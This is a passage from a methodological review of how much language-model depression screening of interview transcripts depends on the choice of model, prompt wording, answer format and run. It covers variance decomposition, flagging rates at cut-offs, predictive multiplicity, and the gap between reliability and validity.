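| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 5 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Three models with a single wording and format do better than one model with all 15 combinations. Reaching 0.55 takes 2,640 symptom ratings per interview, and the result is still poor for scores that have to meet a fixed cut-off.

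These figures describe a clinic that picks its configuration at random, but real clinics don't pick a new one for each patient. Kishore's (2026) tutorial on generalizability theory for language models, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains that researchers can treat a model as fixed if they only want to draw conclusions about that model. The model's offset then no longer counts as error, and its particular way of rating each person counts as part of the score. Applying that rule to Lin's components gives the following results for one configuration.

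| What stays fixed | Dependability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 |
| Model | 0.27 |
| Model and answer format | 0.47 |
| Model, answer format and wording | 0.75 |

Fixing the transcript version too would bring dependability close to 1, because Lin's method involves no random draws. A clinic that never changes its configuration can therefore get very repeatable scores from these models. The low figure of 0.11 applies when the clinic compares its scores with another clinic's, or with its own after an upgrade. Neither dependability figure measures whether the scores are correct.

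### Telling run noise from prompt effects

Because Lin read the answer probabilities directly, runs could differ only by small numerical amounts. The analysis can't separate these differences from the interaction of all five parts, but the two together account for only 1.9% of the variance. When a model draws its answers at random, researchers need to run each prompt several times to tell run-to-run noise from prompt effects.

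Kishore illustrates this with simulated ratings from three models of 120 written requests, using four wordings and five runs. Runs of the same configuration agree closely (median Krippendorff's alpha 0.93), but when differences between models and wordings count as error, a single configuration has a generalizability of 0.74 and a dependability of 0.67. Repeating it five times raises generalizability only to 0.78, while spreading four runs over two models and two wordings raises it to 0.88. Because Kishore chose the variances in the simulation, these results illustrate the method and are not evidence of how real models behave.

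Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured run noise directly. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Run noise accounted for 10.6% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and prompts for 36.4%. For the number of ideas, run noise accounted for 33.7% of the variance, prompts for 4.2%, and differences in how models responded to each prompt for another 10.8%. With only one run per prompt, the team could not have separated this last interaction from run noise, and could easily have mistaken the combined 45% or so for an effect of prompts.

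A study that runs each prompt once can set only an upper limit on the effect of changing the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions with changes such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model's answers were right. But they ran each version once, and they acknowledge that run noise may be responsible for part of that share.

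In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) separated run-to-run variation from the effect of changing the instructions in a labeling task, which is closer to screening. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 questions and labeled each comparison a win for one model or a tie. Yorke ran each of eight sets of instructions at least twice at temperature zero, then subtracted the average disagreement between identical runs from the disagreement between different instructions.

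| Change to the instructions | Verdicts that differed | Expected from reruns alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 21.2% | 0 |
| Added task description | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy as the main criterion | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict only, without reasoning | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 points |

More than a quarter of the verdicts changed under the new criterion, but the reruns indicate that about three-quarters of that change was noise. When rerun, the instructions that asked for reasoning gave different verdicts on 18% to 21% of questions, compared with 2% to 7% for those that asked only for a verdict.

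Run noise matters more when screening a patient than when scoring a benchmark, because a benchmark score averages it out over many questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. Run noise was large for individual responses but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average safety score.

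### Is the model usually the largest source?

In Messing's safety test, the choice of judging model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses added 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, the standard deviation between three judging models was two to four times that between ten runs of one model, which makes the variance roughly 5 to 17 times as large.

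The closest parallel to Lin's study comes from finance. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had models from seven companies score transcripts of 1,946 calls between executives and analysts on 13 measures. The table compares their average results with results from the studies that report shares for individual scores.

| Study | Differences between the texts or people rated | Model | Prompt | Run noise |
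|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | 10.5% | 30.0% | 7.7% wording, 5.9% format | At most about 2% |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri | 34.4% | 33.4% | Only one prompt per measure | Not separated |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | Only one task | 40.9% | 36.4% | 10.6% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | Only one task | 51.3% | 4.2% | 33.7% |

The model's share of the variance is large in every row, but the text's share depends heavily on what the models are rating. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that differences between transcripts explained 74% of the variance in sentiment ratings but only 13% in integrity ratings. Depression may be closer to integrity, since a model often has to infer it from indirect evidence.

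The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the judging model explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy 1.2%, and their interaction 5.6%. Lin's model-by-format interaction follows the same pattern. A prompt that corrects one model's scores could therefore make another's worse.

Shares of variance also depend on which options researchers include. In a second test, Messing gave models multiple-choice questions under four prompts, and everything related to prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in average accuracy. That figure excludes a fifth prompt, which didn't tell models to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many answers. Including it and counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Lin's grid has a milder version of this problem, because the letter formats ranked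 people less accurately than digits did and probably inflate the format components. When Lin kept only the digits, though, the model component was still 2.4 times the person component.

Differences between models can be the signal rather than error. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models survey questions about values to find out how the models differ. In 42% of the usable combinations of model and question, noise from runs and prompt wording together exceeded the differences between models. That is probably an overestimate, because they added the standard deviations of the two kinds of noise instead of their variances, and because they asked GPT-4o each wording once with random sampling on, which counted some run noise twice.

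### Larger models that reason

Lin picked these small models, of at most 21 billion parameters, because their files were already on the workstation. Larger models ranked participants better (the rank correlation between size and median AUC was 0.82), and their configurations agreed more with each other. But even Qwen2.5 14B, which had the highest median AUC, flagged from 1% to 82% of participants depending on the other configuration choices. Two of the models were designed to reason, but Lin had both answer directly.

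Recent models that do reason can agree much more closely when the evidence is clear. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, decide whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct. They ran each model with three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 configurations. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 questions, and agreement fell below 90% on only 47. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but they took most of the reference verdicts from the models' majority vote.

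That task was much easier than rating depression because the prompt included the correct answer. The same study found more variation when the models rated how toxic sentences were, which people also disagreed about more. Model choice was the largest source of variance in both tasks. Boustanifar and Mansouri mainly tested cheaper models, but they report that newer frontier models disagreed less and that a substantial gap remained. Lin's percentages may therefore be too high for current models, but there is little reason to expect the differences to disappear for interviews that don't cover every symptom.

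### Would clinicians agree more?

No clinicians rated Lin's transcripts, so it is unclear whether 31% disagreement is unusually high. The 21% disagreement between doctors in Boberg and colleagues' study comes from a single textbook case of depression, whereas Lin's participants ranged from no symptoms to severe ones.

*AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* compared ten faculty members with five language models at estimating how difficult exam questions would be for a borderline student. These estimates help set the pass mark.

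| Source of variance | Faculty | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between questions | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Some raters stricter than others | 16.4% | 2.6% |
| Raters disagreeing about particular questions | 65.3% | 50.5% |

The first row also gives the dependability of a single rater, so one model's estimates were more dependable (0.47) than one faculty member's (0.18). Models trained on similar text may agree because they make the same mistakes, and five models are too few to measure differences in strictness precisely. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that clinicians would have agreed more than Lin's models did. To test that, several clinicians would have to rate the same DAIC-WOZ transcripts.

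## How the cut-off turns score shifts into different decisions

The AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so two configurations with the same AUC can flag very different numbers of people at the same cut-off if one gives higher scores than the other.

### Equal AUCs, unequal referrals

Lin illustrates this with Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Of each model's 80 configurations, Lin uses the one with the median AUC, which is 0.81 for Qwen and 0.80 for Mistral. The table shows how each would classify 100 people, 30 of whom have positive questionnaires.

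| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Positive questionnaires missed | 14 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Negative questionnaires flagged | 8 of 70 | 51 of 70 |
| Labels that match the questionnaire | 78 | 48 |

Mistral 7B misses almost nobody with a positive questionnaire, but a clinic using it would still have to assess 80 of every 100 people. With Qwen2.5 7B, the clinic would have far fewer people to assess but would miss nearly half of the people with positive questionnaires.

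This example is extreme because Lin chose the pair with the largest gap in the number flagged among pairs of models whose median AUCs differ by at most 0.02. The Qwen2.5 7B configuration in the table also has a typical AUC for that model but flagged only 24% of participants, while half of the model's configurations flagged at least 67%. Across all pairs of configurations with similar AUCs of at least 0.70, the median gap was 28 people per 100.

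### From offset to the number flagged

Across the 11 models, the median offset (average score minus the same people's average PHQ-8 score) ranged from −0.8 points for gpt-oss 20B to +7.3 for Llama 3.2 1B. Lin fitted a curve that predicts the share of people flagged from the offset:

share flagged = Φ[(offset − centre) / spread]

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The centre is the offset at which a configuration flags half of the participants, and the spread determines how steeply the flagged share rises with the offset. Near the centre, each extra point of over-rating adds about 13 flagged participants per 100, which implies a spread of about 3.1 points.

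| Offset compared with the centre | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| 4 points lower | 10% |
| 2 points lower | 26% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 2 points higher | 74% |
| 4 points higher | 90% |

A one-point difference matters less further from the centre. Going from 4 to 5 points above the centre flags only four or five more people per 100, because the configuration already flags nearly everyone.

The curve explained 91% of the variance in the share flagged, and 90% when Lin applied it unchanged to the new interviews. But Lin notes that the relation is partly built in, because the offset and the share flagged both summarise the same scores. The average PHQ-8 score is the same for every configuration applied to the same people, so the offset is the configuration's average score minus a constant. If every configuration's scores followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the formula would hold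 exactly, even for a program that drew its scores at random without reading the transcripts.

The close fit shows that differences in the spread of scores had little effect here, although they could have had a large one. For example, a configuration with an average score of 8 would flag about 2% of people if its scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, but 34% if the standard deviation were 5 points.

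The narrow spread also helps explain why over-rating by one point has such a large effect. Participants' own PHQ-8 scores vary much more. If those scores followed a bell curve, shifting them all by one point would move only about seven people per 100 across a cut-off at the curve's centre.

### How much disagreement do unequal rates force?

If one configuration flags 24 people and another flags 80, they must disagree about at least 56. An identity separates this forced disagreement from the rest. Let A and B be the labels from two configurations, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and let pA and pB be the shares they flag. The configurations disagree when only one of them flags a person:

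P(A≠B) = P(A=1,B=0) + P(A=0,B=1)

People whom both configurations flag count towards both pA and pB, so they cancel out in the difference:

pA − pB = P(A=1,B=0) − P(A=0,B=1)

The sum of two numbers always equals the gap between them plus twice the smaller one. Therefore,

P(A≠B) = |pA − pB| + 2 min{P(A=1,B=0), P(A=0,B=1)}

Suppose configuration A flags 50 of 100 people, configuration B flags 30, and 25 people are flagged by both. The configurations disagree about 30 people, because A alone flags 25 and B alone flags five. A flags 20 more people than B, which makes at least 20 disagreements unavoidable. The other 10 occur because the configurations flag different people, and they would disappear only if A also flagged everyone B flagged.

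Among configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70, pairwise disagreement was 40%. Because the configurations flagged people at different rates, 38 percentage points of that disagreement were unavoidable, and only 2.3 points remained. On average, only about one person in 100 was flagged by the configuration with the shorter list but not by the one with the longer list. Unequal flagging rates also accounted for almost all of the disagreement in the "defensible core" (95%) and with one standard configuration per model (98%).

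Safak (2020), in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score*, derives the forced part of the disagreement for any number of labels and proposes an agreement score that removes it. That score would be misleading for screening. If Mistral 7B flagged everyone that Qwen2.5 7B did, the two would score a perfect 1 despite giving 56 people different labels, while Cohen's kappa would be about 0.15. Safak also quotes Jacob Cohen, who introduced kappa, as writing that forced disagreement "has the same negative consequences" as any other.

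### Equal numbers, different people

The small remainder makes it tempting to conclude that the configurations agree about who is most depressed and differ only in how many people they flag. But their rankings can be completely different, as in this invented example:

| Patient | Score from a strict configuration | Score from a lenient configuration |
|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | 13 |
| Y | 9 | 14 |
| Z | 8 | 16 |

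With a cut-off of 10, the strict configuration flags only X and the lenient one flags all three. They disagree on two of the three, which is unavoidable when one configuration flags one person and the other flags everyone. But they also rank the three in opposite orders, so if the clinic had one appointment, it would go to X under the strict configuration and to Z under the lenient one.

Very unequal flagging rates also limit how much other disagreement is possible. Suppose one program flags a random 5% of people and another flags a random 95%. They disagree about 90.5% of people, and the difference in rates accounts for 90 of those percentage points. The remainder is only half a percentage point, even though neither program uses the transcripts.

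To compare the rankings, Lin selected the 57 participants each configuration scored highest, matching the number with positive questionnaires. Because the lists were the same length, none of the disagreement came from selecting different numbers of people. Pairs of configurations that used expected values and had an AUC of at least 0.70 still differed on 18% of participants (95% interval 15% to 21%), or about 34 people. Each list in a pair contained about 17 names, or 30%, that were missing from the other. Two random lists of 57 would differ on 42% of participants, so the configurations agreed much better than chance (kappa about 0.57).

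Two configurations can have the same average score and the same ranking but put different numbers of people above 10 because their scores have different spreads. Subtracting each configuration's offset would therefore not have isolated the differences in ranking.

The 18% may be too low, because Lin used the participants' questionnaires to choose which configurations to include. The figure was 21% in the defensible core, which involves no such selection, and 25% with one standard configuration per model. In the new interviews, the corresponding figures were 20%, 21% and 22%.

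Shorter lists overlapped less. When each configuration selected only the top tenth of participants, disagreement fell to 9%, but 46% of the names on one list were missing from the other. A clinic with few appointments could therefore see a low disagreement rate while nearly half of its referrals depended on which configuration it used.

Some choices mainly change how many people a configuration flags, while others also change which people it ranks highest. The table gives the median share of participants whose decision changed. The equal-number column includes only configurations that use expected values.

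| Choice changed | Cut-off of 10 | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
| One overall rating instead of eight symptoms | 24% | 15% |
| Unmentioned symptoms scored as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Answer letters reversed | 20% | 21% |
| Whole conversation instead of participant's words | 11% | 17% |
| Psychiatrist persona | 7% | 8% |

Reversing the letters changes about a fifth of decisions even when both versions flag the same number of people, so it does more than raise or lower everyone's score. Including Ellie's words changes more decisions when the numbers flagged are equal than at the cut-off of 10. This is probably because some configurations flag almost everyone or almost no one at that cut-off, so a change in their rankings rarely changes a decision.

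### Who gets conflicting decisions

The two kinds of disagreement affect different people. The next table gives the chance that two configurations decide differently about a participant, again using expected values and an AUC of at least 0.70. The figures in brackets are from the new interviews.

| Participant's own PHQ-8 score | Participants | Cut-off of 10 | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 86 (36) | 44% (47%) | 9% (13%) |
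| 5–9 | 46 (21) | 43% (42%) | 25% (24%) |
| 10–14 | 30 (13) | 40% (38%) | 27% (30%) |
| 15–24 | 27 (16) | 33% (27%) | 25% (22%) |

People with scores of 0 to 4 account for 48% of all disagreement at the cut-off of 10, but they are also 46% of the original participants. Surprisingly, the labels of this low-scoring group are no more stable than those of people near the cut-off. Selecting the top 57 people under each configuration removes most of this disagreement, because few configurations rank people in this group that high.

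It helps people with severe symptoms much less. For participants who scored 15 or more, the chance of conflicting decisions falls only from 33% to 25%. If a clinic had a fixed number of appointments, such a patient would gain or lose a place about a quarter of the time when the configuration changed.

### Shifted scores from larger models

Larger models can also rank patients well but score them too high or too low overall. *ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 204 recorded clinical interviews. It used a separate prompt for each symptom or group of related symptoms on the Hamilton depression and anxiety scales, and required the model to cite evidence before giving a rating. The table compares some of the models' total scores with trained clinicians' ratings. The absolute-agreement ICC counts a constant offset between the two as error, while the consistency ICC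 ignores it.

| Scale | Model | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.822 | 0.781 | 3.3 |
| Depression | Claude Sonnet | 0.829 | 0.755 | 3.6 |
| Depression | Llama 4 Scout | 0.839 | 0.743 | 4.4 |
| Anxiety | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.927 | 0.926 | 2.2 |
| Anxiety | GPT OSS | 0.905 | 0.831 | 3.9 |
| Anxiety | Llama 4 Scout | 0.617 | 0.209 | 16.6 |

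On the depression scale, Llama 4 Scout had the highest consistency ICC of the five models and the lowest absolute agreement. On the anxiety scale, its totals were off by an average of 16.6 points out of a possible 52, and it ranked patients much less accurately than the other models did, so an offset explains only part of its error.

Vail and colleagues describe the models as "stable but not calibrated". Their ICCs compare models with clinicians, so "stable" refers to how the models ranked patients, not to consistency across repeated runs. They did not apply a screening cut-off, so the study can't show how many labels the offsets would have changed.

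The offsets also differed between the two patient groups. Gemini's two depression ICCs were almost equal for 121 people from eating disorder services, at 0.890 and 0.888, but were 0.804 and 0.645 for 83 people in a depression study. Llama's gap was larger in the eating disorder group. The cause is unclear because the groups also had different interview formats and the team set their reference ratings differently. A clinic therefore can't assume that a model's offset in one study will apply to its own patients.

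Vail and colleagues then added experts' scoring conventions to the depression prompts, such as ignoring insomnia with an obvious external cause. They conclude that this improved absolute agreement, but their results are mixed. The absolute-agreement ICC rose for two models, fell for two and stayed at 0.774 for DeepSeek R1. (The abstract reports an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.877, but the results table lists that number as DeepSeek's correlation with the clinicians.)

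### Predictive multiplicity

Equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) calls this predictive multiplicity. In its simplest example, 100 cases fall into four groups of 25, and each of four classifiers gets a different group wrong. All four are 75% accurate, but any two disagree on the 50 cases that one of them gets wrong, and no case gets the same prediction from all four.

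Two classifiers can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so their disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two screens that are each 90% accurate can disagree about at most 20% of people. Within this limit, models with similar accuracy can still disagree about many people. In data on criminal reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for over 17% of people. Across all models within that margin, the choice of model could change the prediction for 44% of people.

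The configurations of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B are not strictly an example of this. They have similar AUCs, but one gives 78 correct labels per 100 and the other 48. The equal-number comparison is closer to one because it removes differences in how many people each configuration flags.

Random differences in training can be enough to cause predictive multiplicity. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of 20 medical image classifiers, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. Of the 1,000 models, 998 did not differ significantly in accuracy from the best copy of the same classifier. Yet the share of images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one classifier of blood cells to 50% for one of breast ultrasounds. Some of these models may not have been equally good,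 since differences of up to 16% in measured accuracy between copies on the ultrasounds were not statistically significant.

Changing the prompt can have the same effect without changing the model. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this prompt multiplicity. Pythia-12B's accuracy on a set of medical questions stayed close to 28% across prompts, varying by about 0.4 percentage points, but its answers to half of the questions changed. With accuracy that low, the error rates don't usefully limit how many answers can differ between prompts. The 50% includes every question whose answer changed under even one prompt, so answers from two prompts picked at random would differ on fewer questions.

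## Whether a stable label is a correct one

A program that flags everyone has a flip rate of zero and a sensitivity of 100%, but it is useless because a clinic could refer everyone without it. Some of Lin's configurations came close to flagging everyone. Llama 3.2 1B flagged a median of 99% of participants, with a median specificity of 2%.

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and validity is whether they measure what they are meant to measure, here depression. A program that flagged everyone who spoke more than 1,000 words would be perfectly reliable. It would look like a real screen because different people would get different labels, but it would be measuring talkativeness.

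### What agreement can rule out

Whenever two configurations disagree about someone, one of them is wrong. Averaged over the two configurations,

error rate = pairwise disagreement / 2 + share of people both label wrongly

Agreement between two configurations does not measure the share of participants that both get wrong, which can be large. In Lin's equal-number comparison, two configurations differed from each other on 18% of participants, but a configuration differed from the questionnaire on 24%. Two configurations were therefore both wrong about roughly 15% of participants (24% minus half of 18%). If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 6%.

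Random variation also limits how well a single run can correlate with any reference:

correlation with reference ≤ √reliability

GPT-3.5's ratings of Cinderella stories had a correlation of 0.32 between runs at a temperature of 1, so a single run could not be expected to correlate with the experts above about 0.57. Even if the runs correlated perfectly, their correlation with the experts could take any value, including zero. This limit applies to correlations, but *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which is about models that judge other models' answers, defines stability and correctness differently and proves that, under its definitions, neither limits the other.

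Matching the reference labels is not conclusive either. The same paper found that judges blind to the quality they were meant to assess could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets.

### Checks that need no questionnaires

A clinic without questionnaire results might choose whichever configuration seems most consistent. Lin tested three ways of doing this. The most familiar is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the ratings of different symptoms go together. For k symptoms,

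α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the symptoms' variances / variance of the total)

The median alpha was 0.91, which would normally count as excellent. But a model that rated all eight of a person's symptoms the same would have an alpha of 1, even if it based the rating on transcript length. The table shows each check's correlation with AUC, with results from the new interviews in brackets.

| Check | Across all configurations | Median within one model |
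|---|---|---|
| Agreement between symptoms (alpha) | 0.02 (−0.06) | 0.51 (0.34) |
| Agreement across rewordings | 0.71 (0.67) | 0.67 (0.59) |
| Agreement between sampled runs | 0.76 | Not reported |

Alpha gave some indication of which of a model's configurations ranked people better, but it was no help in choosing between models.

Lin calculated agreement between sampled runs from the answer probabilities. The measure works like a consistency ICC, with the random draws as the error, so a configuration gets a high value only if it gives different people clearly different scores. That is probably why this check tracked AUC. A configuration that gave everyone an expected total of 20 would get zero, even if its labels almost never flipped. The rewording check also uses correlations between people's scores, so it has the same advantage over a flip rate.

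Lin then used the rewording check to choose a configuration for each model. In the new interviews, the chosen configuration had a higher AUC than the model's median configuration in 9 of 11 models, as Lin had predicted. But this comparison was too easy, because the selection rule allowed only configurations that used expected values, while the median also included those that used the most likely rating. Fairer comparisons gave weaker results.

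| Compared with | Models in which the rule's choice did better | Average difference in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Median configuration with expected values | 8 of 11 | +0.035 |
| Median configuration with expected values and digits | 6 of 11 | −0.005 |
| Fixed default | 5 of 11 | −0.004 |

The fixed default used the questionnaire's own wording, digits, expected values and only the participant's words. Most of the rule's gain came from avoiding letters, which a clinic could have done without running the check. The median AUC was 0.71 for letters and 0.66 for reversed letters, compared with 0.78 for digits. Large changes under rewording are still a useful warning, but the most stable configuration isn't necessarily the best.

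### What else the scores respond to

The average score across 330 configurations was far more stable than the score from any single configuration, but it explained only 53% of the variance in participants' PHQ-8 totals. Some of the unexplained variance is error in the questionnaire. Some may come from other characteristics of the speaker or the interview. These are the same every time a model reads the transcript, so they can produce the same errors repeatedly.

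A stable label might reflect post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) rather than depression, which could be tested because the participants had also completed a PTSD questionnaire. Only 4% of configurations produced scores that correlated significantly more strongly with the PHQ-8 than with the PTSD scores. That would be hard to achieve even for a good measure of depression, because the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.84.

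Lin also found that, among participants below the PHQ-8 cut-off, those with more PTSD symptoms screened positive under more configurations than others with the same PHQ-8 score (partial correlation 0.36, and 0.23 in the new interviews). The models may have been mistaking trauma for depression, but models that responded only to depression could also produce this pattern. If two people both score 8 on the PHQ-8 and one has many more PTSD symptoms, that person is probably somewhat more depressed than the score suggests, because the conditions overlap and the PHQ-8 is imperfect.

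The link with amount of speech was similar in strength, at 0.25 and 0.26. Ellie's questions had a median AUC of 0.59, so they contained far too little information about depression to explain the best configurations' results.

These influences could also distort comparisons between groups. On the questionnaires, women reported slightly more depression than men, but the difference of 0.20 standard deviations was not statistically significant. Men scored higher than women in 16% of configurations, and 14% of configurations produced a statistically significant difference. A researcher who used one of these configurations could get the same misleading result on every run.

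Li and colleagues found similar overlap when they used larger models. Depression estimates from both the diagnostic and the life-history interviews correlated with participants' anxiety, PTSD and general distress. Estimates from the diagnostic interviews were more strongly linked to drug use, while those from the life-history interviews were more strongly linked to extraversion and conscientiousness. The models may therefore have picked up somewhat different traits from each interview.

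When a model's label consistently differs from a questionnaire result, the model isn't always wrong. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) compared models' labels for institutions' public statements with survey results. They point out that texts and surveys can capture different aspects of the same thing, and that their survey may itself have been biased. Likewise, a patient may describe distress in an interview that they played down on the questionnaire, or the reverse.

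### Reliable judges with a bias

The clearest examples of stable mistakes come from models that compare two chatbot answers and choose the better one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such judges at temperature zero. They showed 16 of them each pair of answers several times in both orders, and measured position bias as

position bias = |share of comparisons won by the first answer − 0.5|

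Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, among the highest in the study, but also the largest position bias, at 0.192. On a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers, its kappa with the reference labels was 0.29, the third lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

This pattern, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox, would be expected from a model that favours one position every time. Setting the temperature to zero also made high reliability easy to achieve. High reliability was not a bad sign in itself, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had a reliability of 0.98, a position bias of 0.038 and a kappa of 0.84 on the harder questions. Swapping the answers could distinguish a model with strong position bias from one with little, which reliability alone could not do. A similar test for PHQ-8 screening is to reverse the answer letters.

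### Scoring simulated counselling

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, studied a task closer to clinical assessment. They created 18 counselling sessions in Japanese, with language models playing both counsellor and client. Fifteen experts rated the sessions from 1 to 5 for overall quality and four specific skills, with 8 to 10 of them rating each session. Four recent models then rated every session three times. The table shows how the models' average scores differed from the experts'.

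| Model | Overall quality | Handling reluctance to change | Average absolute difference, all five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.17 | +0.93 | 0.60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +1.37 | +0.99 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.53 | +1.18 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.93 | +1.50 | 1.21 |

Single-run ICCs ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, and the team concludes that high reliability did not ensure agreement with the experts. For example, every model had an ICC of at least 0.90 when rating partnership between counsellor and client, yet GPT-5.5's ratings were about three-quarters of a point higher than the experts'.

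Across the five ratings, though, reliability was partly related to agreement with the experts. The two ratings that differed most from the experts' scores, overall quality and handling reluctance, also had the lowest ICCs. These low ICCs don't necessarily mean that the scores changed much between runs. For the six sessions in which Claude 3 Opus played a counsellor, Gemini gave an overall score of 5 in all 18 ratings, while the experts' average was 3.25. Those scores were perfectly repeatable, but they add nothing to the ICC because they don't distinguish one session from another.

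The models' written reasons often praised a respectful tone and orderly planning, while the experts criticised shallow responses to emotion. The experts also disagreed among themselves. The ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the ratings and 0.03 for handling reluctance, partly because the simulated clients showed little reluctance. The expert average is therefore a weak guide to which session handled reluctance best. The disagreement is less of a problem for the difference in overall quality, because random disagreement should mostly cancel out over 162 ratings.

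### Does disagreement identify likely mistakes?

If a configuration screens someone positive in three of five runs, at least two of the five labels are wrong, whatever the reference result is. A person with a 50% chance of either label gets the wrong one half the time. Instability therefore identifies people whose labels are unreliable, but it is harder to tell how many wrong labels it misses.

Lin's results suggest that stable labels miss many people with positive questionnaires. Lin adjusted the cut-offs using 40 participants' questionnaires. Among the other participants, the majority label was correct for 86% of those on whom at least 80% of configurations agreed, and for about 58% of those with less agreement. Even where the configurations largely agreed, the majority label missed 44% of people with positive questionnaires.

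Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) found in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* that the kind of mistake matters. They had Llama 3.3 70B read reports of heart scans and record how narrowed each artery was. They measured its uncertainty in a single run as the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. They compared its answers with those of radiologists who read the same reports and with the results of a later, more accurate test on the patients.

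| | Differs from radiologists reading the same report | Differs from the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Arteries | 110 of 1,077 (10%) | 476 of 1,641 (29%) |
| AUC for predicting the difference without model uncertainty | 0.805 | 0.618 |
| AUC with model uncertainty | 0.862 | 0.625 |

The model's uncertainty helped predict when it had misread a report, though 41 of the 110 misreadings were among its more confident answers. Uncertainty barely helped predict when the report would conflict with the later test. Among arteries where the model's answer could be compared with both the report and the test, the answer conflicted with the test in 42 cases, and the model had read the report correctly in 38 of them.

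A depression interview can mislead a model in the same way. The participant who reported a change in appetite in one interview had described eating healthily in the previous one, and that earlier transcript gave no reason for uncertainty. Rerunning the prompt can show that a transcript's meaning is uncertain, but it can't recover a symptom the patient never mentioned.

Models can also repeat some misreadings on every run. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions and looked for wrong answers that kept the same meaning in 15 further runs at a temperature of 0.5. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A detector that measured variation between answers had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent ones. The low AUC for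 consistent errors is largely due to the study's design, since the team had selected errors that didn't vary.

A second model may expose errors that the first makes consistently. When Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Comparing models would probably catch fewer errors in yes-or-no screening than on factual questions, which have many possible wrong answers, because two models that both mislabel a transcript must give it the same label.

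Several matching runs can also seem to prove more than they do. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, five runs would all be wrong 0.03% of the time if its mistakes were independent between runs, but 20% of the time if it repeated every mistake. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated answers for every model and prompt it tested. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that agreement between repeated answers overstated the accuracy of even the best models, and overstated that of smaller models by more.

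Asking the model how strong its evidence is may catch some mistakes. Li and colleagues did this for each symptom, then changed weakly supported positive answers to negative. For life-history interviews, the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's estimates and the diagnostic score rose from 0.57 to 0.64. For the diagnostic interviews, where the evidence was usually explicit, it stayed at 0.90.

### A borderline patient or a fragile prompt

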